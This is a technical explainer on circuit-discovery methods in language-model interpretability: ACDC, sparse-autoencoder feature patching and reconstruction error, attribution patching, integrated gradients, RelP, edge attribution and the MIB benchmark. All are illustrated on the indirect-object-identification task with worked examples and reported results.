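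Every head scored at least 1%, but this is a low threshold, especially since Wang and colleagues could choose K to suit each head. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 only just met it, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. The absolute value also lets a head pass for the wrong reason. After the other two name movers were removed, removing name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this rise counts towards the head's score.

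*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses a different criterion and finds a far smaller circuit. It searches for the smallest set of heads that is sufficient for the task. With a threshold of 0.9 on its measure of sufficiency, that set in GPT-2 small is three of the four S-inhibition heads. No single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. This fits the published circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads are the main channel for information about the repeated name. It also suggests that the count of 26 heads depends partly on what one chooses to include, such as backup heads that do little in normal use.

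The classes carry over only partly to other models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looks for the same types of head in three models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia 1B, ablating previous-token heads lowered performance on IOI by 82 percentage points, while ablating the heads that looked like name movers raised it by 7. In OLMo, previous-token heads didn't help, and the important heads were late heads that attend to the repeated name and directly lower its score. A head's attention pattern therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it causes the answer in a new model.

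### ACDC: automating the search

Wang and colleagues found the circuit through a long series of hand-picked experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). ACDC treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It removes edges, and a head drops out of the circuit when no remaining edge connects it to the output.

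ACDC begins with the full graph G as its candidate circuit H. It visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input and tries to remove each edge that leads into them. To test an edge from w to v, it replaces what v receives from w with the value from a counterfactual run, giving a new candidate H′. It removes the edge for good if

KL(G ‖ H′) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

where KL(G ‖ H) is the average KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the candidate circuit, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise the edge stays. Removed edges remain at their counterfactual values during all later tests, so the algorithm judges each edge inside an already pruned model.

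This lets ACDC partly handle redundancy. If either of two edges is enough to produce the output, removing the first one tested changes nothing, so ACDC leaves it out. The second edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works, but it contains only one of the two causes, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues reported a case on a different task where the order in which they tested edges affected the results.

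On 50 IOI prompts from a single sentence template, with τ = 0.0575, ACDC took eight minutes and kept nine heads. All nine belong to the published circuit and are enough to do the task, but they include neither of the negative name movers. Those appeared only when Conmy and colleagues lowered τ to about 0.004. At that setting, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including some from heads that Wang and colleagues had not included, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

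ACDC did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence. Maximising the logit difference favours cutting every connection that works against the right answer, so ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold. Some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, several times that of the full model. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the published circuit's edges from the rest across a range of thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference.

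Later methods replace many of the patching runs with faster estimates, which can miss parts of the circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that one gradient-based method dropped S-inhibition heads when limited to a small circuit, because each head scored low on its own. A hybrid method kept all four S-inhibition heads by using the fast method to discard only the least promising edges and a slower method to evaluate the rest.

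All of these comparisons treat the published circuit as the right answer, although Wang and colleagues themselves showed that it is incomplete. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) documents that GPT-5 can describe the IOI circuit from memory, down to individual heads, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. A language-model agent that appears to rediscover the circuit while doing interpretability research may therefore be recalling it.

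### Choosing heads with a sparse autoencoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) used an SAE to pick out heads without patching. They collected IOI prompts and altered versions in which a third person does the giving, so that neither of the first two names is clearly the right answer. They ran GPT-2 small on both kinds, averaged each head's output over the sentence's positions, and trained an SAE on the results from just ten prompts.

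For each head and prompt, they kept only the number of the most active SAE feature, which they call a code. If Pᵢ is the set of codes that head i produces on the IOI prompts and Nᵢ the set it produces on the altered ones, the head's score is

uᵢ = |Pᵢ ∖ Nᵢ| / |Pᵢ ∪ Nᵢ|

A head with codes {3, 8, 12} on IOI prompts and {3, 5} on altered ones scores 0.5, because two of its four distinct codes appear only on IOI prompts. The circuit consists of the heads that score above a threshold. The process takes seconds, and unlike ACDC at ordinary thresholds, it found both negative name movers.

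Unlike the large dictionaries described earlier, this SAE compressed the activations, with 200 features for vectors of 768 entries, and its features served only to select heads. The final circuit consists of whole heads. A high score shows that a head's output changes between the two kinds of prompt, but doesn't prove that the change affects the answer.

O'Neill and Bui did test the finished circuit causally. They replaced every head outside it with its value from a prompt with the other name as the subject, which is a harsher replacement than the averages that Wang and colleagues used. They scored the published circuit in the same way:

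| What keeps its base values | Heads | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 144 | 3.55 | 1.00 |
| Published circuit | 26 | 4.11 | 1.08 |
| O'Neill and Bui's circuit | 40 | 3.62 | 1.01 |
| No heads | 0 | −3.55 | 0.00 |

Their 40-head circuit comes closer to the full model than the published circuit does, but it uses 14 more heads. They set its threshold to best match the published circuit, so the choice of heads was not independent of the earlier work. A random set of 40 heads from outside the circuit scored about −2, so the selection is clearly better than chance at finding the heads that matter.

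### How a part can outscore the whole

Both circuits in the table have a higher logit difference than the full model. This is possible because the logit difference is a sum of contributions for and against the right name. If some heads contribute +5 and others −1.5, the full model scores 3.5, while a circuit that leaves out the opposing heads scores 5. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from their circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

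Missing negative name movers can't explain the 4.11, however, because the published circuit includes both of them. A likelier explanation lies in the heads outside the circuit and the values that replaced theirs. Assume, as a simplification, that contributions add up and that swapping the names reverses their sign. If the circuit's heads contribute x and all the others y, then

x + y = 3.55 and x − y = 4.11

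which gives x = 3.83 and y = −0.28. On this reading, the outside heads slightly favour the wrong name in normal use, and replacing them with values from a swapped prompt turns a small handicap into a small bonus. Real heads interact, so the numbers are only illustrative. They do show that a circuit can exceed 100% without the researcher having found anything better than the model's own mechanism.

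The score also depends on the prompts. On their single template, Conmy and colleagues measured 3.24 for the published circuit and 4.11 for the full model. O'Neill and Bui also report 4.11, but for the circuit, which scored higher than the full model in their test.

### What the name of a head leaves out

Suppose a researcher patches S-inhibition head 8.6 and the logit difference falls by 1. The head belongs in the explanation, but the result doesn't show what information it passed on. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and that position matters more. The head could be reducing the name movers' attention to the name "John" or to the position where "John" first appeared. Patching the whole head changes both signals, so the fall could come from either or both.

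*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) suggests that head 8.6 contains separable parts. It breaks the model's weights into smaller components and finds several within 8.6. Three of them strongly influence where negative name mover 11.10 attends, while another isn't among the strongest influences. A circuit diagram with a single arrow from 8.6 to 11.10 would be correct but would not show which part of 8.6's output 11.10 uses.

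## Patching sparse autoencoder features on the name task

SAE features are smaller units than attention heads, so patching them might separate signals that a head such as 8.6 combines. Cunningham and colleagues patched features on IOI sentences in 2023 and based their claim of finer localisation on the result.

### The procedure

Their sentences look like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and the counterfactual version has another name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob". In the running example, this means replacing "Mary" with "Alice" and leaving both mentions of "John" alone. The researchers choose one layer of the model and take four steps:

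1. Run the counterfactual prompt, and save the output and the SAE's codes at every token.
2. Run the base prompt up to the chosen layer and compute the codes there.
3. At every token, shift the residual stream by the difference between the two runs' codes, for a chosen set of features F.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with that of the counterfactual run.

The third step replaces the base activation x at each token with

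x_patched = x + Σⱼ (dⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ, summed over the features j in F

where cⱼ is the feature's code in the base run, dⱼ its code in the counterfactual run, and fⱼ its direction. If F is empty, the base run continues as normal, because the formula edits the activation itself and never substitutes the SAE's reconstruction for it. A chosen feature changes at every token where its two codes differ, and the researchers count all of this as one patch.

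They score the result by its KL divergence from the counterfactual output:

KL = Σₜ P_patched(t) · ln(P_patched(t) / P_counterfactual(t))

The measure heavily penalises leftover probability on the old answer because the patched distribution comes first. If the patched run still gives "Mary" a probability of 10% and the counterfactual run gives it 0.01%, that token alone contributes 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.69.

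The experiment changes only the indirect object, so it can detect features that represent that name, but not features that only represent the repetition of "John". Some of the name features are probably active at the name's own token, where the residual stream has contained the word from the start. Changing them there would work much like editing the prompt, and later layers could then select the new name as usual. Cunningham and colleagues report the effect for all tokens together, so it is unclear how much of it arises this way. Their experiment is better evidence about where the model stores the name than about how it selects which name to output.

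### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a dictionary has three features, with directions

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1), f₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

It may help to think of them as "Mary", "Alice" and "some name or other". At one token the base activation is x = (2.7, 0.8). The base codes are (2, 0, 1) and the counterfactual codes are (0, 3, 1). The SAE's reconstruction of the base activation is

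x̂ = 2(1, 0) + 0(0, 1) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

so its reconstruction error is (2.7, 0.8) − (2.6, 0.8) = (0.1, 0). Patching all three features gives

x_patched = (2.7, 0.8) − 2(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) + 0(0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, 3.8)

The third feature has the same code in both runs, so including it in F makes no difference. The counterfactual reconstruction is 3(0, 1) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 3.8). Every feature now has its counterfactual code, but the patched vector still differs from this reconstruction by (0.1, 0), which is the error from the base run.

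The example also shows that patching one feature can change the activation along another feature that overlaps with it. Patching only f₂ moves the activation to (2.7, 3.8), and the code of f₃ is supposed to stay at 1. But the directions f₂ and f₃ have a dot product of 0.8, so the activation's component along f₃ rises by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Later layers compute from the activation rather than the codes, so any layer that uses the f₃ direction will respond to that rise. The measured effect of patching "Alice" therefore includes some of the effect of "some name or other". Principal components don't have this problem because they are perpendicular. Most pairs of features in a space of a thousand dimensions would overlap much less than these two, but a dictionary with more features than dimensions can't avoid overlap altogether.

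### What remains after patching every feature

Let y be the activation in the counterfactual run and ŷ the SAE's reconstruction of it. When F contains the whole dictionary, the sum in the formula equals ŷ − x̂, and

x_patched = x + ŷ − x̂ = ŷ + (x − x̂)

Patching everything thus produces the counterfactual reconstruction plus the base run's error. The distance from the activation that the researcher wanted is

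x_patched − y = (x − x̂) − (y − ŷ)

or the base error minus the counterfactual error. If the counterfactual activation in the example was really (0.5, 4.1), its error is (−0.1, 0.3), and the patched vector misses it by (0.2, −0.3).

The patch would be exact if the SAE made the same error in both runs. Errors in representing what the two sentences share, such as grammar, may largely cancel. But if the SAE fails to capture part of each name, the patched run keeps some information about "Mary" and lacks some about "Alice".

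All later computation depends on the residual stream at the patched layer, so matching the counterfactual activations exactly at every token would bring the KL divergence to zero. Patching all the principal components achieves this, because a full set of perpendicular directions can rebuild any vector. An SAE usually leaves some divergence even when every feature is patched. This remaining divergence is only an approximate floor, since a smaller set of features might by chance bring the output closer to the counterfactual than the full set does.

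The design of the SAE can make the two errors less alike. In a TopK SAE, a tiny change in the activation between runs can push a feature from just below the cutoff to just above it, so its code jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value. Because the activation has hardly changed, the error must change to offset most of this jump, and the two errors no longer cancel.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how common such jumps are, using ablations rather than counterfactual prompts. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active one layer later in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that turned on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the codes. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose codes rise smoothly from zero, the share was only 5%. Cunningham and colleagues used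 ReLU, so these jumps probably affected their results much less than they would affect a repeat of the experiment with a TopK SAE.

### The result on Pythia-410M

Pythia-410M has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. The main experiment patched layer 11, counting from zero, halfway through the model. Cunningham and colleagues trained their dictionaries on about 7 million activations from the start of the Pile, a large public collection of text, without giving extra weight to IOI sentences. They compared dictionaries of different sparsity with PCA and with the dictionary with no sparsity penalty (α = 0).

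The sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches than PCA to bring the output equally close to the counterfactual one. They also needed smaller edits, measured by the average length of the change to the activation. This rules out the explanation that a few features did well only because each patch made a very large change. The α = 0 dictionary did not have this advantage over PCA, so training an autoencoder isn't enough. Sparser dictionaries also levelled off at a higher divergence, as expected from their larger reconstruction errors.

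Cunningham and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't state by what factor the features reduced the number of patches needed. An appendix has the equivalent curves for layers 3, 7, 15, 19 and 23, but they discuss only the layer 11 result.

Some of the advantage in the number of patches follows from sparsity alone. Suppose an SAE has 50 active features on a given token in each run. At most 100 codes can then differ between the runs, so 100 patches are enough to transfer everything the SAE has captured at that token. With PCA, nearly all 1,024 codes will differ, because they are rarely exactly zero. The SAE could therefore need fewer patches even if its features didn't correspond to anything the model uses. The smaller edits are better evidence that they do, since sparsity doesn't guarantee smaller edits. A stricter control would be another dictionary that is just as sparse but with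 directions chosen another way.

### How the features were ordered

Cunningham and colleagues used ACDC to decide which features to patch first. They treated the features as a flat list, in which each one contributes independently to the KL divergence, and ordered them separately for each decomposition. The set F consisted of the first k features in the ordering.

Even in simple cases, how much patching a feature reduces the KL divergence depends on which features have already been patched. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between the output and the target. Suppose two features each move the output one unit towards a target that is two units away. In suitable units, the divergence falls from 4 to 1 after the first patch and from 1 to 0 after the second. The first feature appears to contribute three times as much as the second, although they do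 the same thing. An ordering of the features can still be useful, but the drop at each step doesn't measure that feature's importance.

The effects of features can also depend on each other through the computation in later layers. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how well the effects of individual features add up in three larger open models, with IOI as one of six tasks. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token and removed random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation, including the reconstruction error, unchanged. They fitted an additive model to the results for 256 subsets and used it to predict the results for 128 others. Its predictions ranked the new subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996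 and improved the ranking in all 18 model-task pairs.

Ma and colleagues also ran something close to the stricter control. They rotated the 16 feature contributions into 16 new vectors with the same span and sum, and repeated the test. The additive model fitted the SAE features better than the rotated vectors in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, it left about 2% of the variance unexplained with features and 12% with rotated vectors. SAE features are therefore more than an arbitrary way to divide up the activation. But the test measures whether their effects are additive, not whether fewer features suffice to change an answer.

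These results suggest that the flat ordering is a reasonable approximation, with two reservations. First, most of the tests used late layers, where less computation remains and effects usually add up better, but half of Pythia-410M lies above layer 11. Second, the tests removed active features, whereas a counterfactual patch also adds features that were absent from the base run. When Ma and colleagues added 16 steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B on a set of exam questions, the additive model did far worse, with a rank correlation of 0.59. That experiment differs from IOI patching in several ways, but it suggests that the effects of adding features may be harder to predict than those of removing them.

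Cunningham and colleagues computed the ordering on "a test set of 50 IOI data points". They mention no second set for drawing the curves, so they seem to have ordered and scored the features on the same 50 examples. If so, the curves somewhat overstate performance, because some features will have ranked highly through quirks of those sentences. PCA had the same advantage, so this probably doesn't explain the gap between the methods, although the SAE's larger dictionary gives the search more candidates, which would favour it slightly. Scoring the same ordering on new sentences and names would show how much these effects matter.

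### The missing comparisons

The experiment did not compare the SAE with MLP neurons, attention heads or independent component analysis (ICA), a method that looks for statistically independent directions. ICA was the strongest alternative to the SAE when Cunningham and colleagues compared how easily a language model could describe each method's directions, so PCA was not the strongest baseline available for IOI.

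A fair comparison with neurons or heads would have required patching them across all the earlier layers. The neurons of one MLP contribute only one term to the residual stream at layer 11, so patching all of them would leave the original word and the other terms unchanged. Researchers would also have had to decide how to compare hundreds of units in many layers with a few features in one layer.

The coordinates of the residual stream would have been easier to add, since they describe the same vector as the SAE features. Mueller and colleagues later found that SAE features were generally no better than hidden dimensions like these at locating causal variables, although for IOI they ran the comparison only on GPT-2's attention heads.

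### How costly the error is

Reconstruction error caused the floor in the IOI experiment. It also raised perplexity from 25 to 40 when Cunningham and colleagues inserted an SAE's reconstruction at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, which means that the probability of the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, to 25/40, or about 63%, of its former value. The two effects aren't interchangeable, because inserting the reconstruction deletes the error, while feature patching keeps the base run's error and lacks the counterfactual run's. Perplexity could therefore rise a lot while the IOI floor stayed low, if most of the information missing from the reconstructions was the same in both sentences.

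More training data has reduced the error but not eliminated it. The public TopK SAEs that Li tested on Pythia-70M were trained on 8.2 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as the layer-11 dictionaries, and still left 10% to 17% of the variance unexplained.

The amount of unexplained variance is also a poor guide to how much an SAE's error affects the model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. But real activations hardly vary in most random directions, and the model is less sensitive to changes in those directions. The gap mostly closed when the random directions resembled the differences between real activations, although this depended on the layer. SAE errors may therefore be no worse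 than other realistic changes of the same size, but such changes can have large effects.

Other work has changed how SAEs are trained and found that a larger error doesn't always harm the model's predictions more. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserve the model's predictions better when their reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that predict text better than the original activations do, and attributes this to the SAE removing a part of the activation that is irrelevant to the prediction. Such a reconstruction may be useful, but it isn't an accurate record of the model's own computation, because the original model had to work with the part that the SAE removed.

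### What the error contains

Whether a better dictionary would lower the floor depends on what the SAE leaves out. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They looked for a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It typically explained about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

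The division matters because a feature missing from the dictionary should end up in the predictable part of the error. Suppose the dictionary has no entry for the name "Vanessa". If the model represents that name as a direction, a matrix can still extract it from x. A larger dictionary might learn the name and reduce the error. The part that no matrix can predict, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, may not consist of missing features at all.

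Several results support this reading. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries of equal sparsity had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so they are weaker evidence than the trend with dictionary size. A better method of choosing the codes for a fixed dictionary reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

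Omitting either part of the reconstruction error harms the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, it restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so if an SAE reconstructs a particular name badly, a larger one trained in the same way may well do so too.

Training on narrower data is another option. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with SAEs trained on clinical text, and found that they had less error than general-purpose SAEs and that a larger share of that error was nonlinear. This fits the idea that the linear part consists largely of features a dictionary could still learn. An SAE trained on many sentences about people might similarly lower the floor for IOI, though it probably wouldn't remove it.

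Missing features are one possible source of error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, also lists dictionary entries that never activate, the shrinking effect of the L1 penalty, and activation structure too dense for a sparse code. Shrinkage is unlikely to account for the linear error that Engels and colleagues found, because the predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation.

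None of these studies split the error on a counterfactual pair. The algebra does constrain the linear part, however. The linear error is Bx in the base run and By in the counterfactual run, so the part of it that remains after patching every feature is

Bx − By = B(x − y)

The difference between the two linear errors depends only on the difference between the two activations, so anything the activations share cancels. The nonlinear errors don't necessarily cancel, since a small change in the activation can alter them unpredictably. To measure how much each part matters for a particular pair of prompts, researchers can patch every feature, measure the remaining divergence, and then add back the missing linear part to see how far the divergence falls.

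Another concern is that partial patches combine values from two sentences into an activation that the model might never produce. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that small changes to a real activation have little effect on the output until they reach a certain size, but that artificial activations built from SAE features lack this plateau. A patched activation is closer to a real one than these are, because it starts from the base run and keeps the error. But once a researcher has patched out "Mary" and not yet patched in "Alice", the output may partly reflect the model's response to an unusual input, and the KL divergence doesn't separate this from the effect of losing the name.

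## Estimating the effect of many units at once

Activation patching takes one run of the model per unit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, which took up to 97 minutes per task. At the same rate, 300,000 SAE features would take nearly three weeks. Skipping features that are zero in both runs removes most of them, but researchers usually want a separate score for each feature at each token, which adds back many units to test. Connections are just as numerous. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes patching all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small individually, but not the roughly one million edges in larger models.

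Most researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which the software used to train neural networks can compute for every internal value at once.

### Attribution patching

Let u be a unit's value in the base run and u′ its value in the counterfactual run. Patching the unit changes the output measure from m(u) to m(u′). If m were a straight line in u, its slope at u would be enough to predict the result:

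m(u′) ≈ m(u) + (u′ − u) · ∂m/∂u

effect(u) ≈ (u′ − u) · ∂m/∂u

The attribution score is the change in a unit's activation times the gradient of the measure with respect to that activation in the base run. If the activation u is a vector, such as a head's output, the product is a dot product. Neel Nanda introduced this method, called attribution patching, in 2023. It takes two forward passes, to get u and u′, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every unit in the model.

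For SAE features, the gradient with respect to the activation x is enough. As before, patching feature j shifts x by (dⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, so its score is

(dⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ · ∂m/∂x

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the codes changed from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 3, 1) and the first two directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the gradient of the logit difference is (1.2, −0.5). "Mary" then scores −2 × 1.2 = −2.4, "Alice" scores 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5, and the third feature scores zero because its code doesn't change. The reconstruction error changes by (−0.2, 0.3), so it scores −0.24 − 0.15 = −0.39. The three non-zero scores add up to −4.29, which is also the score of the whole activation. The error's share of this total, about 9%, is the part of the estimated effect that isn't assigned to any feature.

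### When the slope misleads

The approximation fails if the slope changes between the base value and the counterfactual value. For example, if m = min(a, 1), with a = 3 in the base run and a = 0 in the counterfactual run, patching a lowers m from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the function is flat at a = 3, so the gradient is 0 and the attribution score is 3 × 0 = 0. If the two runs are swapped, the gradient at a = 0 is 1, so the score is 3, three times the true effect.

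This can happen in many places in a transformer. An attention weight that is already close to 1 barely changes when the head's query changes slightly, although a large change to the query could redirect the head completely. The model also rescales the residual stream before each block by a factor that depends on the stream itself, and Nanda blamed this normalisation for poor estimates in the residual stream.

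*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured the error in attribution patching by comparing its scores with the results of real patching in eight models. It used 100 IOI prompts, with the two names swapped in the counterfactual versions. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the scores contained almost no information about the true effects. Attribution patching was more accurate for attention outputs.

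### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a path between the two runs:

score(u) = (u′ − u) · (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂m/∂u at point i

where Z is the number of points. For min(a, 1), five midpoints between 0 and 3 are 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the score has size 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This is much closer to the true effect of 1 than the plain gradient's 0. Ten midpoints give 0.9 and a hundred give 0.99. The placement of the points matters when there are few of them. A common formula evaluates the gradient at the end of each step nearer the base run, which here means 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, and gives only 0.6.

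In a language model, researchers also have to choose what to move along the path. Marks and colleagues move the activations themselves. At each step, they set a layer's units to a mixture of their base and counterfactual values and let the later layers recompute. If a single unit moved alone, the exact integral would equal its true patching effect. Moving each unit alone would take a separate series of runs for every unit, so in practice researchers move all the units in a layer together and repeat the process for each layer.

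In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed a version that needs less compute because one series of runs covers the whole model. They vary the inputs by mixing the token vectors of the two prompts in different proportions, then run the whole model on each mixture and record the gradient at every unit in every layer.

Arora and colleagues point out that this version averages a unit's gradients over the path and multiplies by the unit's total change, as if the unit had changed at a constant rate. Suppose a unit rises from 0 to 2 during the first half of the path, while the gradient is 0, and stays at 2 during the second half, while the gradient is 1. The unit never changes while the output is sensitive to it, so it should get no credit, but this version gives it 2 × 0.5 = 1. An older method called conductance avoids this error by multiplying each step's gradient by the unit's change in that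 step, but recent benchmarks haven't used it.

### From units to edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to connections. As in ACDC, patching the edge from component w to a later component v changes only what v receives from w. Because the residual stream is a sum, a change in w's output changes v's input by the same amount, and the score is

score(w → v) = (w′ − w) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

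Each edge needs only one extra dot product, so the same three passes that score 144 heads can also score all 32,491 edges. The gradient can again be averaged over a path, which gives a method called EAP-IG. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default. It also includes EAP-GP, a variant that chooses a different path to avoid regions where the gradient is flat and needs about twice as much compute. The extra compute may not improve the results. On IOI, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports an area under the faithfulness curve of 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP in a normally trained model.

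### RelP: freezing the nonlinearities

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but changes how the gradient passes through the model's nonlinear parts. It borrows its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks' outputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues run the model normally and then treat certain quantities as constants during the backward pass:

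- the attention weights, so that a head becomes a fixed weighted sum of its values;
- the factor by which normalisation rescales the residual stream;
- the ratio of output to input in each MLP neuron's nonlinearity.

In the example, min(a, 1) maps 3 to 1, a ratio of 1/3. Freezing that ratio turns the function into m = a/3, whose slope is 1/3, so the score has size 3 × 1/3 = 1. This matches the true effect, but only because the counterfactual value is 0. If it were 1, the true effect would be 0, since min(3, 1) and min(1, 1) are equal. RelP would give 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67, while the plain gradient would correctly give 0. Freezing the attention weights also has a drawback, because the score then leaves out any effect that comes from changing where a head attends.

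Newer models such as Llama need one more rule because their MLPs multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If these quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication to avoid this double counting.

On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found smaller gains for attention outputs, and they note that RelP requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture.

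The methods require very different amounts of compute. The last column gives the number of passes needed for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, assuming five steps for integrated gradients.

| Method | What it needs | Approximate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | One forward pass per edge | 32,491 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | One forward and one backward pass per step, for each layer | 120 |
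| Integrated gradients over inputs | One forward and one backward pass per step | 10 |
| Attribution patching, EAP or RelP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | 3 |

### The benchmark's circuit track

MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has a circuit track for comparing such methods on equal terms and a separate track for testing whether units match particular variables. The circuit track covers four models and four kinds of task, including IOI, and its hidden test set for IOI uses names that don't appear in the public data. Each method scores edges or whole components. The benchmark then builds ten circuits from those with the highest scores, containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and measures the faithfulness of each.

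Its distance score, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the faithfulness curve and the line at 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where C_k is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges and f is its faithfulness. Zero is best, and a faithfulness of 1.2 counts as badly as 0.8. Random scores get about 0.75, which is easy to reproduce: if faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit has half the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1, the area is 0.5 + 0.25. A companion score, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve itself, so it rewards circuits that exceed the full model.

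The IOI distances were:

| Method | Replacement value | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | Counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP | Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP | Optimised constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
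| EAP-IG over inputs | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG over activations | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | Counterfactual | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

For GPT-2, changing only the replacement values, from means to counterfactual values, raised EAP's score from 0.03 to 0.29. But the benchmark also tested the finished circuits with counterfactual values, which favours methods that used them to find the circuits. A score based on means estimates the effect of setting an edge to its average value, which the test never did. The gap is therefore good evidence that scoring and testing should use the same replacement values, but weak evidence that means are worse in general. The optimised constants, which Li and Janson had designed to do the least damage, did no better than means here. Mueller and colleagues had trained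 them separately from the circuit to save computing time, so this wasn't a full test of the idea.

Selecting whole components worked badly because each one counts as all its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the allowed number of edges. Integrated gradients made a large difference only for Qwen.

Small differences in the table mean little. The integral runs over circuit size on a linear scale, so tiny circuits barely affect the score. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 1% of the edges, and of 1 from 2% upwards, would score about 0.014. Few scores in the table are better, yet the method would be useless to someone who wanted an explanation with a few dozen edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 study, illustrates the problem on another task, where EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach a faithful circuit.

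### Why exact patching doesn't always win

Every gradient method in the table approximates exact patching, but exact patching does not always score best. It came first on GPT-2, but for Qwen its distance was 0.49, worse than the 0.15 of the crudest approximation. It also did poorly on a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Exact patching scored 0.28 there and EAP 0.73, on a scale where 1 means that a method ranks every true edge above every false one and 0.5 is chance.

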